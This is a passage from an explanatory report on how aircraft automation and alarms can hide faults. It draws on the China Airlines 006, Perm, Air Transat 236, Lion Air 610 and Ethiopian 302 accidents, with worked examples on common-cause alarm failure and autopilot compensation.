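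It is hard to tell how much this mattered. The stops and starts made the situation harder for the captain to understand, but BEA thought it was doubtless too late by then to regain control. The same logic may have done more harm at the beginning. A few seconds after the switch to alternate law, the nose-up inputs should have produced several seconds of stall warning. The pilots heard only a brief one, because some measured speeds had dropped below 60 knots. The pilot who wasn't flying asked what it was. He may not have recognised such a short warning, or may have thought it irrelevant.

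The ice was therefore a shared-cause fault, since it removed the stall protection and also cut short the first stall warning. The warning stopped again later, after the probes had cleared, because the stall had become deep enough to switch it off. BEA recommended that the European regulator require a review of how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds.

### What nineteen stalls had in common

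Flights 1951 and 447 both ended in stalls, but the events leading to them differed. The nineteen stall accidents that Sherry and Mauro analysed shared a sequence, from trigger to mode change to wrong command, but the details varied and no single remedy would have prevented them all. The right action differed between accidents, and the cockpit gave crews no clear cues for choosing it.

Sherry and Mauro note that the accidents happened while the aircraft were slowing towards their minimum safe speed. A crew expects the speed to fall on an approach to landing, and the early part of a dangerous slowdown looks the same as a planned one. This is how the crew of flight 1951 missed the idle thrust.

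Sherry and Mauro criticise fixes aimed at one kind of failure, including low-speed alerts, for guarding against the last accident rather than the next. This criticism is persuasive for a fix that blocks one trigger, since the next accident may have another, but less so for a low-speed alert, which works whatever caused the speed to fall. Such an alert comes late, but on flight 1951 it could have sounded up to 24 seconds before the stick shaker.

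The study includes only accidents, so it can't show how often crews stop the same sequence in time, as the Turkish Airlines crew did at Damascus the day before flight 1951. The description of the aircraft as sound is also only loosely accurate, because sensor failures were among the triggers.

### Why a shared cause changes the odds

Let *p* be the chance that a hazardous fault occurs on a given flight, and *q* the chance that the alert for it is out of order at the time. If the two failures are independent, the chance of a hazard without an alert is *p* × *q*.

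When one fault can both cause a hazard and disable the alert, the chance of a hazard without an alert is *p* × β, where *p* is the chance of a hazardous fault and β is the share of those faults that also disable the alert. This holds however reliable the alert is in other circumstances.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 1 in 100,000 and *q* is 1 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a hazard without an alert occurs on 1 flight in 100 million. If one hazardous fault in ten also disables the alert, β is 0.1 and a hazard without an alert occurs on 1 flight in a million. Assuming independence would then underestimate the danger by a factor of 100, which is β divided by *q*.

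In practice, an alert can fail either way, so the full chance is *p* × [β + (1 − β) × *q*]. With the same values of *p* and *q*, it gives these results:

| Share of hazardous faults that also disable the alert (β) | Hazards without an alert |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 flight in 100 million |
| 0.01 | About 1 flight in 9 million |
| 0.1 | About 1 flight in 1 million |
| 1 | 1 flight in 100,000 |

When β is much larger than *q*, making independent breakdowns of the alert rarer hardly helps. If β is 0.1 and engineers make these breakdowns ten times rarer, the total falls by less than 1%. To lower it substantially, they would have to reduce β, for example by giving the alert a different sensor.

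Under Sherry and Mauro's reliability figures, a crew can miss at most one failure in 10,000. If every hazard without an alert ends in an accident, β can be no higher than 1 in 10,000, so shared causes would have to be very rare.

That assumption is too pessimistic, because crews notice some hazards without an alert. Suppose they miss half of the hazards that come without an alert and 1 in 100 of those that come with one. If β is 0.1, then out of 1,000 hazardous faults, 100 come without an alert and crews miss 50 of them. Crews miss 9 of the other 900. The faults without an alert are a tenth of the total but account for 50 of the 59 misses, or about 85%.

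An alert's β depends on the kind of fault. For the position alarm on the *Royal Majesty*, β was low for brief GPS faults and close to 1 for a lasting loss of the satellite signal. Anyone who had tested the alarm only with brief faults would have concluded that it worked well.

The crew isn't a fully independent safeguard either. Safety planning for lost airspeed readings assumed that pilots would first steady the aircraft and then work out what was wrong. On flight 447, the crew failed to steady the aircraft, which also made the diagnosis impossible. BEA says the safety model in such a case is in "common failure mode".

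### A blackout with two separate failures

A hazard and a missing warning can have separate causes. On 14 August 2003, a power failure spread from Ohio across eight US states and into Canada. According to EEPower's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*, three of the utility FirstEnergy's high-capacity lines short-circuited on trees it had failed to trim. Its employees did not know that their line-monitoring software had stopped working.

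That software included an alarm program that, IT World Canada reported, gave operators visible and audible signs of events on the power system. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes a fault hidden among about four million lines of code. The faulty code and the branches near the power lines were separate problems, so fixing one would not have fixed the other.

The chance of this combination is therefore closer to *p* × *q*. But *q* can be large if nobody notices that the alarm has failed. Suppose an alarm system breaks down once every 10,000 hours. If someone notices within an hour, the chance that it is broken at any given moment is about 1 in 10,000. If it usually stays broken for 100 hours, the chance is about 1 in 100.

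Operators get no warning whether an alarm has stopped or is receiving bad data, but engineers need different checks to detect the two faults. A simple check that the alarm program was still running could have alerted FirstEnergy's staff. The same check would have found nothing wrong on the *Royal Majesty*, because the position alarm was running correctly but comparing two positions that contained the same error.

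NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the organisation that oversees the reliability of North America's grid, attributes the blackout to the decisions and failures to act of the people and organisations responsible, not to the tree or the alarm program. If such decisions count as causes, the two failures may have had a common cause in how FirstEnergy was run. Even when neither failure triggers the other, a company that neglects both its trees and its software has both a high *p* and a high *q*, so multiplying the industry's average figures will underestimate its risk.

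## Why does automation that copes with a fault also hide it?

The *Royal Majesty*, flight 1951 and flight 447 all involved bad data, but automation can also hide a fault when its sensors, modes and alarms are all working properly. If something pushes an aircraft to one side, the autopilot counters the push and keeps the aircraft flying straight. This prevents the veering or tilting that would usually alert the pilots. This is called compensation. The automation cancels a disturbance, so the quantity it controls stays normal while the disturbance grows.

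The aircraft's path looks normal, but some evidence of the fault remains in the increased control needed to keep it that way.

### Small error, growing effort

Suppose an autopilot is holding the wings level while something rolls the aircraft to the right, weakly at first and then more strongly. Let *d* be the strength of this disturbance, measured as the number of degrees the control wheel must turn to cancel it. Let *u* be the number of degrees the autopilot has actually turned the wheel. The aircraft rolls in proportion to the difference:

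roll rate = *a* × (*d* − *u*)

A simple autopilot turns the wheel in proportion to the bank angle (the sideways tilt), up to a limit *L*:

*u* = *K* × bank angle, but never more than *L*

While *d* is below the limit *L*, the autopilot turns the wheel until *u* almost equals *d*, which leaves a bank angle of about *d* / *K*, a tiny angle if *K* is large. When *d* is above the limit, *u* stays at *L* and the aircraft rolls at *a* × (*d* − *L*), faster as *d* grows.

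Suppose the disturbance grows by 0.2 degrees of wheel per second, with *K* = 10 and *L* = 20 degrees. Each degree of uncancelled disturbance rolls the aircraft at half a degree per second, so *a* = 0.5.

| Time | Wheel needed | Wheel applied | Bank angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds | 10° | 10° | 1° |
| 90 seconds | 18° | 18° | 1.8° |
| 100 seconds | 20° | 20° (limit) | 2° |
| 110 seconds | 22° | 20° | 7° |
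| 120 seconds | 24° | 20° | 22° |
| 130 seconds | 26° | 20° | 47° |

The bank angle changes by 2 degrees in the first 100 seconds and by 45 degrees in the next 30. The disturbance grows at the same slow rate throughout, but a pilot watching only the bank angle would think something had suddenly gone wrong at 100 seconds. Watching the wheel would have let the pilot notice the problem before then.

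A better autopilot makes the fault harder to see. Doubling *K* halves the bank angle during the first 100 seconds, but the wheel still reaches its limit at 100 seconds, because that time depends on the disturbance and not on how precisely the autopilot cancels it.

### China Airlines flight 006

China Airlines flight 006 followed this pattern closely on 19 February 1985. The Boeing 747 was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet, with 274 people on board, when its outer right engine lost power. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs what happened from the flight data recorder.

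With less thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. The normal remedy is the rudder, the vertical panel on the tail that swings the nose left or right. But this autopilot could move only the panels on the wings that roll the aircraft, not the rudder, so it turned the control wheel to the left.

| Local time | Control wheel | Bank angle |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | About 2° left |
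| 10:13:05 | About 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | About 22.9° left | Level |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | About 20° left; captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

The autopilot's correction also made the problem worse. Holding the aircraft straight with the wheel alone made it fly slightly sideways, which added drag and slowed it further. As the speed fell, the autopilot had to turn the wheel even further.

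The captain knew about the engine and the falling speed. According to the NTSB, the only other sign that the situation was getting worse before the aircraft rolled was the movement of the control wheel, which pilots don't normally check when they scan their instruments. The captain's hands weren't on the wheel, so he didn't feel it turn. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control".

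That explains the period up to the limit better than what followed. After the aircraft passed through wings level, the artificial horizon, right beside the speed indicator the captain was watching, showed it rolling to the right for 52 seconds before he disconnected the autopilot. The NTSB named his preoccupation with the engine problem and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and overreliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

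The aircraft rolled onto its back and fell more than 30,000 feet. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the clouds and he could see the horizon. It landed in San Francisco with parts of its tail missing and two people seriously injured.

### Two layers of compensation at Perm

Unequal thrust also played a part in the crash of Aeroflot-Nord flight 821, a Boeing 737, near Perm, Russia, on 14 September 2008, which killed all 88 people on board. This time both engines were running, but the right one gave more thrust than the left when the thrust levers were level. The *Final Report* of the Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates air accidents in Russia, describes two automatic systems that dealt with the mismatch one after the other.

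First, the autothrottle kept the engines' fan speeds equal for most of the flight by setting one lever 13 to 15 degrees ahead of the other. The uneven levers were an obvious cue, and a crew had photographed them on the same aircraft the day before.

During the descent, the autothrottle disconnected, as it was designed to do when the thrust became too uneven and the autopilot was turning the control wheel a long way to compensate. The crew noticed the alert, and the captain told the co-pilot to control the engines by hand. The alert correctly showed that the autothrottle was off, but not that the autothrottle had been balancing the engines. The pilots then moved the two levers together, which made the thrust uneven again.

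The autopilot was now the only system holding the wings level. For the next seven minutes the crew could have noticed the mismatch from the fan speed gauges or the position of the wheel, but neither pilot corrected it or used the rudder. On the approach, the co-pilot added power to stop the speed from falling. The thrust became more uneven, the autopilot turned the wheel to its limit of about 25 degrees, and the aircraft began to roll left at 2 degrees per second. Thirteen seconds later, at a bank of 32 degrees, the co-pilot turned the wheel himself.

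He got the wings level again, so the mismatch that compensation had hidden did not lead straight to the crash. The aircraft hit the ground almost three minutes after the roll began. In the meantime, the co-pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot, struggled to control the speed and height, and asked the captain to take over. The captain turned the wheel the wrong way. The committee found that he was disoriented, poorly trained for the aircraft and probably tired, and that he had alcohol in his body.

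### Air Transat flight 236

On 24 August 2001, Air Transat flight 236, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic at night from Toronto to Lisbon with 306 people on board. According to the FAA's *Airbus A330-243*, fuel began leaking from the right engine at 04:38. Eighteen minutes later, an automatic system designed to manage the aircraft's balance, not to counter the leak, started moving fuel forward from a tank in the tail.

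That fuel went into the wing tanks, where it made up for some of what was leaking out. It could hide a falling level in a wing tank, but not the loss from the aircraft as a whole, because moving fuel between tanks doesn't change the total. The total therefore remained a good cue. A crew can find a leak with simple arithmetic:

fuel lost = fuel at takeoff − fuel burned − fuel remaining

The crew checked the fuel every 10 degrees of longitude. At 30° west, 19 minutes into the leak, the quantity was within 1% of the plan. The next check was due at 20° west, but the tail tank ran out before they got there. The computer scientist Ladkin describes the message that appeared at 05:33 as a report that all the fuel in the tail tank had gone to the wings. He also notes that unusual oil readings on the right engine had occupied the crew since 05:04.

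Also at 05:33, the crew noticed that the fuel was unbalanced between the wings, according to the GPIAA's *All Engines-out Landing Due to Fuel Exhaustion* (2004), the official Portuguese investigation. They treated the imbalance as the problem. AVweb's *Official Report* explains that they worked from memory, without the checklist that would have warned them about a possible leak, and fed fuel from the good side into the leaking one. The pilots were now compensating for the imbalance by hand, and more fuel was lost through the leak as a result.

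The right engine stopped at about 06:13 and the left at about 06:26. The crew glided to an air base in the Azores, and everyone survived. The investigators criticised the crew's procedures but also found that the aircraft had given no "clear, unambiguous indication or warning that a fuel leak existed", as FlightGlobal's *Praise and blame from accident investigators for crew* reports. They recommended an alert that compares the fuel the engines have used with the fuel left in the tanks.

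Skraaning and Jamieson, who study how automation fails, classify both flight 236 and the flight at Perm as cases of automation camouflaging a problem. The label fits Perm better, because on flight 236 the automatic transfer hid part of the leak only as a side effect, and for no more than 37 minutes.

### American Eagle flight 4184

Compensation by the automation probably explains least about the crash of American Eagle flight 4184. The plane, a twin-propeller ATR 72, crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, on 31 October 1994, killing all 68 people on board. It had been circling in icy cloud while waiting to land in Chicago. The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996) found that a ridge of ice had built up on the wing behind the de-icing boots, the inflatable strips that break ice off the front edge.

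The ridge affected the ailerons, the hinged panels near the wingtips that roll the aircraft. Air flowing over an aileron normally pushes it back towards its neutral position. Behind the ice, the flow separated from the wing and forced the ailerons away from neutral instead. According to *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), the crew retracted the flaps, then the ailerons suddenly deflected, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft rolled sharply to the right. With the flaps retracted, a wing needs a larger angle of attack to produce the same lift, which makes separation more likely.

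The FAA's *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212* confirms that the autopilot was flying until that moment, so any earlier change in the feel of the controls would have been easy to miss. But the NTSB calls the reversal "sudden and unexpected". If the force appeared all at once, the autopilot had little to hide beforehand, and a pilot flying by hand would have had little warning either. The autopilot did, however, hand over the aircraft at the worst time. According to the NTSB, a pilot needed 60 pounds of force on the wheel to keep the wings level when the reversal began.

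The main cue was the weather. French investigators at the BEA argued that the accident happened because the crew stayed in known icing conditions, against company policy. The NTSB put more blame on the manufacturer, ATR, for not telling airlines everything it knew about how freezing rain and drizzle affected the aircraft's handling and autopilot. These explanations are compatible, because the crew could see that they were in ice but had not been given all the information about how it could affect the aircraft.

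### Taking over at the limit

When an autopilot disconnects or a pilot switches it off, the whole disturbance acts on the aircraft, including the part the autopilot had been cancelling. In the worked example, the autopilot is cancelling 20 of the 24 degrees after 120 seconds, so the aircraft is rolling at 2 degrees per second. If the pilot disconnects the autopilot and the wheel springs back to the centre, all 24 degrees take effect and the roll rate jumps to 12 degrees per second.

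If the pilot then takes three seconds to respond, the bank angle goes from 22 degrees to about 58. If the pilot had taken over after 50 seconds, with the same delay, it would have gone from 1 degree to about 16. A later takeover leaves the pilot with a stronger disturbance and an aircraft that is already banked more steeply.

Something like this happened on flight 006. In the three or four seconds after the captain disconnected the autopilot, the control wheel returned from about 20 degrees left to the centre, although the aircraft was already banked 64 degrees to the right.

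The pilot also needs time to understand the situation. The NTSB cites research showing that people who have been monitoring a system can't control it well straight away, because they first have to work out what state it is in. A pilot who takes over at the limit has to learn how much pressure the wheel needs, and in which direction, while the aircraft is already rolling. Someone who had been flying by hand would already have a rough idea of both from feeling the wheel get heavier.

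However, an autopilot usually reaches its limit before the aircraft does. On the 737 at Perm, the autopilot could turn the wheel only about 25 degrees, but the wheel must turn 87.5 degrees to deflect the wing panels fully. On the 747, nobody had used the rudder. Both aircraft were still controllable when their autopilots reached their limits, which is why the co-pilot at Perm could level the wings.

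Boeing's training manual for the 747 gave a safer sequence for handling an engine failure with the autopilot on. The pilot was to add thrust, adjust the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred, and only then disconnect the autopilot, with a firm hold on the controls. Because the rudder is already correcting for the failed engine by then, little changes when the autopilot disconnects.

### Would pilots be better off without it?

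Pilots would almost certainly not be better off, in general, without automation that compensates for faults and disturbances. Autopilots and autothrottles constantly correct for gusts and small imbalances, and a pilot who had to do this by hand would have less attention for everything else. Even on flight 006, more than three minutes passed between the loss of thrust and the loss of control. The same engine had lost thrust on two flights earlier that week, and both crews restarted it at a lower altitude and continued to their destinations. Those crews had enough time to handle the problem, but their flights don't show how much of that time they owed to the autopilot.

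Flight 821 is more direct evidence, because the crew lost their automation and did worse. Flying by hand, they let the speed fall to between 110 and 113 knots three times, when it should have been at least 130. On one of these occasions, according to the Interstate Aviation Committee, an automatic trim system lowered the nose and stopped the speed from falling far enough to set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall. The system kept the warning silent by keeping the aircraft away from a stall, so the crew probably wouldn't have been safer without it.

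When automation compensates for a fault, it may be easier to put off repairs. The thrust mismatch first appeared on 6 August, more than five weeks before the crash. Crews reported it in the aircraft's log many times, but the maintenance staff didn't fix it. They had listed the autothrottle as out of service, but four crews used it anyway. If the aircraft had pulled noticeably to one side on every flight, it might have been harder to keep in service.

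As with the nineteen stalls, accident records alone can't show which effect is larger. Comparing the two effects requires knowing how often crews would lose control if they handled these faults by hand from the start, and how often they lose control when the automation handles them first. Suppose crews flying by hand would lose control in 10 of 1,000 such faults, and that with compensation, 50 of the 1,000 reach the automation's limit before anyone notices. Compensation would then do more harm than good only if crews lost control in more than 10 of those 50 cases (20%).

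Even if the true figure is far lower, it justifies letting the automation cancel disturbances, but not silently. The aviation researcher Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argues that cockpit displays should show when the automation is approaching a limit. In the worked example, an alert at 15 degrees of wheel would come when the aircraft was banked only 1.5 degrees, 25 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit.

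## What if alarms sound but do not point to the automation?

In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the pilots had alarms almost from takeoff. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, the left angle-of-attack sensor gave a falsely high reading, which set off a stall warning and several other alerts. The same reading triggered a function called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down, but none of the alerts identified MCAS.

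The main accounts are the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) and the *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) from Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB).

### What MCAS sensed and did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found that they affected the aircraft's handling at high angles of attack. Certification rules don't allow the controls to get lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to meet those rules, and to keep the handling close enough to the previous model's that pilots wouldn't need simulator training to switch.

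MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Its angle determines where the nose settles when nobody pushes or pulls the control column, and adjusting it is called trimming. Pilots usually trim with thumb switches that run an electric motor, but they can also turn a wheel by hand. The cockpit scale runs from 0 units (fully nose down) to 17.

The original MCAS acted when three conditions held together:

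- the autopilot was off
- the flaps were fully retracted
- the angle of attack from one sensor was above a threshold, which varied with speed.

The aircraft had two sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On Lion Air 610, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right. On flight 302, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one's never went above 15.3.

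According to KNKT, MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, so a full activation took about 9 seconds (2.5 / 0.27). In a real near-stall, MCAS would have moved the stabiliser back once the angle of attack fell. But because the false reading stayed high, MCAS did not move it back.

If the pilots had not used the thumb switches, MCAS would have acted once and stopped. Using the switches interrupted MCAS but also reset it, so it acted again five seconds after the pilot let go. Boeing assumed that pilots would fully reverse the MCAS trim each time. If MCAS takes away 2.5 units of trim and the pilot restores only 1.5, the aircraft loses 1 unit in every cycle. A stabiliser that starts at 5 units is down to 2 after three cycles, and the fourth activation takes it to the nose-down limit.

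Trimming all the way back was also slow, because with the flaps up the thumb switches ran the motor at a lower speed than MCAS did. On flight 302, the captain needed nine seconds of trimming to undo seven seconds of MCAS.

The crews had several controls that might have stopped it:

- Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS.
- The thumb switches stopped it for five seconds after each use.
- Extending the flaps kept it off.
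- The autopilot kept it off while engaged. On flight 302, the crew's first two attempts to engage the autopilot failed, and it disconnected 32 seconds after the third succeeded.
- Two cutout switches stopped it completely by cutting power to the motor, but this also disabled the thumb switches.

### What the crews could perceive

| Cue | What it suggested | What produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Left stick shaker | The aircraft is about to stall | The false angle |
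| "IAS DISAGREE" message | One of the two airspeeds is wrong, but not which | The left computer used the false angle to calculate airspeed |
| "ALT DISAGREE" message | One of the two altitudes is wrong, but not which | The left computer used the false angle to calculate altitude |
| "FEEL DIFF PRESS" light | A fault in the system that gives the column its resistance | That system had been in its high-angle setting for over 30 seconds |
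| Heavy control column | The aircraft needs trimming | MCAS had moved the stabiliser |
| Trim wheels turning | Something is moving the stabiliser | MCAS, although another function also turns the wheels in a normal climb |

The pilots could therefore tell that something was wrong and that the nose kept dropping. To find the cause, they had to work out that the left sensor was faulty, and then that something was using its readings to move the stabiliser.

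According to *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024), a person watching the sensor's readings would have realised that it had failed, because an aircraft that is climbing and accelerating normally can't be stalling the whole time. The pilots had no display of the angle of attack, but they could have reasoned the same way from the stick shaker, since their speed was high and the nose nearly level. Linking the sensor's failure to the stabiliser was much harder, because no display connected them and, before the Lion Air crash, neither the pilots' manuals nor their training mentioned MCAS.

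An alarm helps identify a cause only if it is less likely to sound under other causes. A false angle-of-attack reading could set off much the same alarms on an older 737, which had no MCAS. Boeing counted 25 stick shaker activations on 737s over 17 years, or roughly one per 10 million flight hours, mostly due to sensor failures. On Lion Air 610, the alarms began two minutes before MCAS first acted. They continued while the extended flaps kept MCAS off, except for 16 seconds when the stick shaker stopped. The alarms therefore gave the crew almost no information about whether MCAS was active.

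### Twenty-one corrections

The stick shaker on Lion Air 610 started at 06:20:35, as the nose lifted off the runway. A minute later, the captain asked the first officer to carry out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer didn't do them, and later had trouble finding the checklist.

MCAS first acted at 06:22:33, when the flaps finished retracting. Eight seconds later the captain called for flaps again, which kept MCAS off for more than two and a half minutes. The crew then retracted them, with no discussion on the voice recording. Barshi and colleagues think the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed out. Extending the flaps had stopped the nose-down trim, but nothing in the cockpit indicated that the two were connected.

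The first officer began reading the checklist at 06:25:17, ten seconds before MCAS resumed. Over the next five minutes MCAS acted 21 times, and the captain countered it each time with the thumb switches. He never mentioned this on the recording, and the first officer was busy with the checklist.

That checklist was unlikely to help. It called for comparing the airspeeds while the aircraft was stable and in trim, and distrusting a reading that was off by more than 20 knots. The aircraft was not in trim, and the two airspeeds differed by only about 15 knots. The first officer also asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, but the controller's figure came from the aircraft's own equipment, so it was not an independent check. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had a similar problem when they copied GPS positions onto their paper chart.

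At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over, without telling him about the constant trimming. The stabiliser was at a safe setting at that time.

| Local time | Movement | Stabiliser afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | MCAS, 8 seconds | 3.4 units, down from 5.4 |
| 06:31:08 | First officer, 1 second | 3.5 |
| 06:31:15 | MCAS, about 3 seconds, then first officer, 1 second | 2.9 |
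| 06:31:19 | First officer, 4 seconds | 3.4 |
| 06:31:27 | MCAS, 8 seconds | 1.3 |
| 06:31:36 | First officer, 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 06:31:43 | MCAS, 4 seconds | 0.3 |

In these 47 seconds, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed it up for 8. He also pulled on the column, eventually with 103 pounds of force. The recording ended at 06:31:54.

Barshi and colleagues suggest that stress narrowed the first officer's attention, because a stall warning just above the runway is frightening and makes it harder to reason. KNKT points to his training record, which included difficulty handling aircraft and identifying checklists. Both explanations may be true.

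Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and respond within three seconds. The captain pulled back within two seconds of the first activation, but he didn't use the thumb switches until the activation had run for ten seconds. KNKT notes that he was reacting to the weight of the column, not to MCAS. Boeing's simulator tests covered a stabiliser movement of 0.6 degrees, not the full 2.5, and did not include a failed sensor with all the alarms it triggers. Its engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one.

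### Why pulling back did not work

On a 737, pulling the column back normally activates a switch under the cockpit floor that stops the motor from trimming the nose down. MCAS was meant to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this switch whenever MCAS was active.

Barshi and colleagues analysed the result by comparing how the system actually behaves (the machine model) with the pilot's mental model of it (the user model).

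| What is trimming the nose down | What happens when the pilot pulls back |
|---|---|
| Autopilot | Trimming stops |
| MCAS | Trimming continues |

The outcome depends on the column's position and on what is commanding the motor. An engineer who knows both can always predict it, but a pilot who knows only the column's position sees the same action work in one case and fail in another. Barshi and colleagues call this apparent non-determinism, meaning that the system follows fixed rules but looks unpredictable because one of its inputs is hidden.

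The researchers' analysis explains why a natural reaction failed, but it explains less about why the aircraft crashed. The thumb switches interrupted MCAS every time, and the Lion Air captain used them successfully for five minutes. The researchers also built their model after the accidents, when they knew which small part of the trim system to examine. Before the accidents, designers would have had to pick that part out from many others.

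### The flight before Lion Air 610

The evening before the crash, another crew flew the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor, which a mechanic had installed that day. The stick shaker was active throughout the flight. The captain handed control to the first officer, then compared the instruments and concluded that his own were wrong. The aircraft failed to climb properly three times. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit warned that it was diving, and the first officer said it was "too heavy to hold back". The captain then used the cutout switches. According to KNKT, the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem.

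A few minutes later the captain turned the motor back on. The nose-down trimming returned almost at once, so he cut the power again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. He had seen that the problem occurred only with the motor on, but he still didn't know why. His safety report said that the speed trim system, a different function that adjusts the stabiliser as speed changes, was running in the wrong direction. He suspected that the difference in airspeeds was the cause.

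The flight shows that a crew could stop MCAS without knowing it existed, but not that most crews would have done so. This crew had a third pilot to help, and had discussed the sensor replacement with the engineer, which KNKT thinks may have helped. Even so, they took more than 70 times the three seconds Boeing had assumed.

The alarms also misled the maintenance staff. The captain recorded the speed and altitude disagreements and the "FEEL DIFF PRESS" light in the aircraft's log, but not the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches. The engineer in Jakarta followed a procedure for the altitude message and flushed the lines that carry air pressure to the left-hand instruments. The procedures for the two disagreement messages didn't require a check of the angle-of-attack values, so the aircraft left the next morning with the same fault.

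### The alert that was missing

An "AOA DISAGREE" alert could have helped the crew that night. It was supposed to appear when the two sensors' readings differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. But the software activated it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20% of airlines had chosen and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020.

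KNKT thinks the crew from Denpasar would probably have logged this alert, and the repair procedure for it included checking the sensor values. It is less certain how much the alert would have helped the pilots of Lion Air 610 in flight, because its checklist contained no action for them to take and the message would have identified the sensors without mentioning MCAS.

### Why knowing about MCAS was not enough

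The NTSB says Boeing had given every airline flying the MAX information about MCAS four months before the Ethiopian crash, and calls EAIB's finding that crews lacked documentation misleading. Giving airlines the information doesn't establish how well these two pilots knew it, but they responded much faster than the crew from Denpasar. MCAS first acted at 05:40:00 UTC. The first officer suggested the cutout switches, and the crew had used them by about 05:40:38. Five seconds later MCAS commanded more nose-down trim, but the stabiliser didn't move.

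The stabiliser was now at 2.3 units, down from 4.6 before MCAS acted, and the thumb switches no longer worked. The first officer tried to trim by hand, using the trim wheel, and reported that it wasn't working. At high speed, the force of the air on the stabiliser can make the wheel too hard to turn. Over the next two and a half minutes, the pilots pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds.

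The aircraft was also flying too fast. The false angle made the left and right airspeeds disagree, so a flight computer stopped sending valid commands to the autothrottle, and the engines stayed near takeoff power. No explicit alert reported this. The only sign on the flight mode annunciator was "ARM", which should have changed to "N1". The pilots could have reduced power by hand, and an overspeed warning was sounding from 05:41:21.

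At 05:42:47 the crew reviewed an earlier caution light labelled "ANTI-ICE", and the captain said "left alpha vane", another name for the left angle-of-attack sensor, which was the faulty part. Less than half a minute later, they restored power to the trim motor and made two short nose-up corrections. Five seconds after the second correction, MCAS acted again, moving the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1.0, and the aircraft went into its final dive.

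The crew had found the right switches, but they still had to recover from what MCAS had already done. At the captain's earlier rate of about 0.2 units per second, returning to 4.6 units would have taken about 11 seconds of continuous trimming. It might have taken longer because the aircraft was now flying faster.

### Silent automation in a noisy cockpit

Some safety researchers describe automation like MCAS as "wrong, strong and silent". It is wrong when its model of the situation doesn't match reality. MCAS's response would have been reasonable in a stall, but the plane wasn't stalling. Automation is strong when it can act without a pilot's command. It is silent when it shows little of what it is doing and will do next, even if the cockpit is full of alarms. Such automation is often hard to redirect too. For example, the only way to stop MCAS for good also disabled the pilots' electric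 trim.

This fits both accidents well, though automation can be strong or silent to different degrees. The Lion Air captain overrode MCAS 21 times in a row, and the trim wheels turned in plain view whenever it acted. The same researchers argue that the risk is general, and that anyone deploying powerful automation should treat it as a top-level failure in safety analysis. Two crashes of one aircraft type are a reason to take the risk seriously, but they can't show how common it is. Boeing has since changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and acts only once.

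Sherry and Mauro's fire alarm analogy fits less well here. The faulty sensor caused both the MCAS activations and the false alarms, but a working one wouldn't have restored the "AOA DISAGREE" alert, which was missing because of a separate software error. The sensor fault mostly set off alarms rather than silencing them, as if a fire in the kitchen had set off the alarm in the garage, so that people reacted at once but looked in the wrong place.

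In the earlier calculation, β was the share of hazardous faults that also disable the alert. That definition would count both flights as hazards with a working alert, so the estimated risk would be too low. For faults like this one, β also has to include cases in which alarms sound but point to something else.

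## How often and how quickly do pilots notice failing automation?

Accident records can't show how often crews notice failing automation in time, but researchers can study this by making the automation fail in a simulator or by collecting pilots' accounts of ordinary flights. In a simulator, they know exactly when the failure began, so they can measure detection latency, the time from then until someone notices it. Pilots' accounts rarely include that time, but they cover problems nobody would have thought to simulate.

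### An autopilot that quietly stops working

*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the US research organisation MITRE, describes an early experiment on passive failures, in which the autopilot stops working without moving the aircraft abruptly. Pilots missed 39 of 216 passive failures, but only 5 of 216 failures in which the autopilot slowly moved the controls. Without a warning light, they took an average of 15.68 seconds to respond to a passive failure and 7.15 seconds to a slow movement.

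These figures are almost sixty years old. Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues ran the experiment for the FAA in spring 1967 to find out how much warning pilots would need when landing in very poor visibility, and reported it in *Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information* (1968). Eighteen pilots, mostly from airlines and averaging nearly 17,000 flying hours, each flew 39 approaches in a Boeing 720B simulator with frosted windows.

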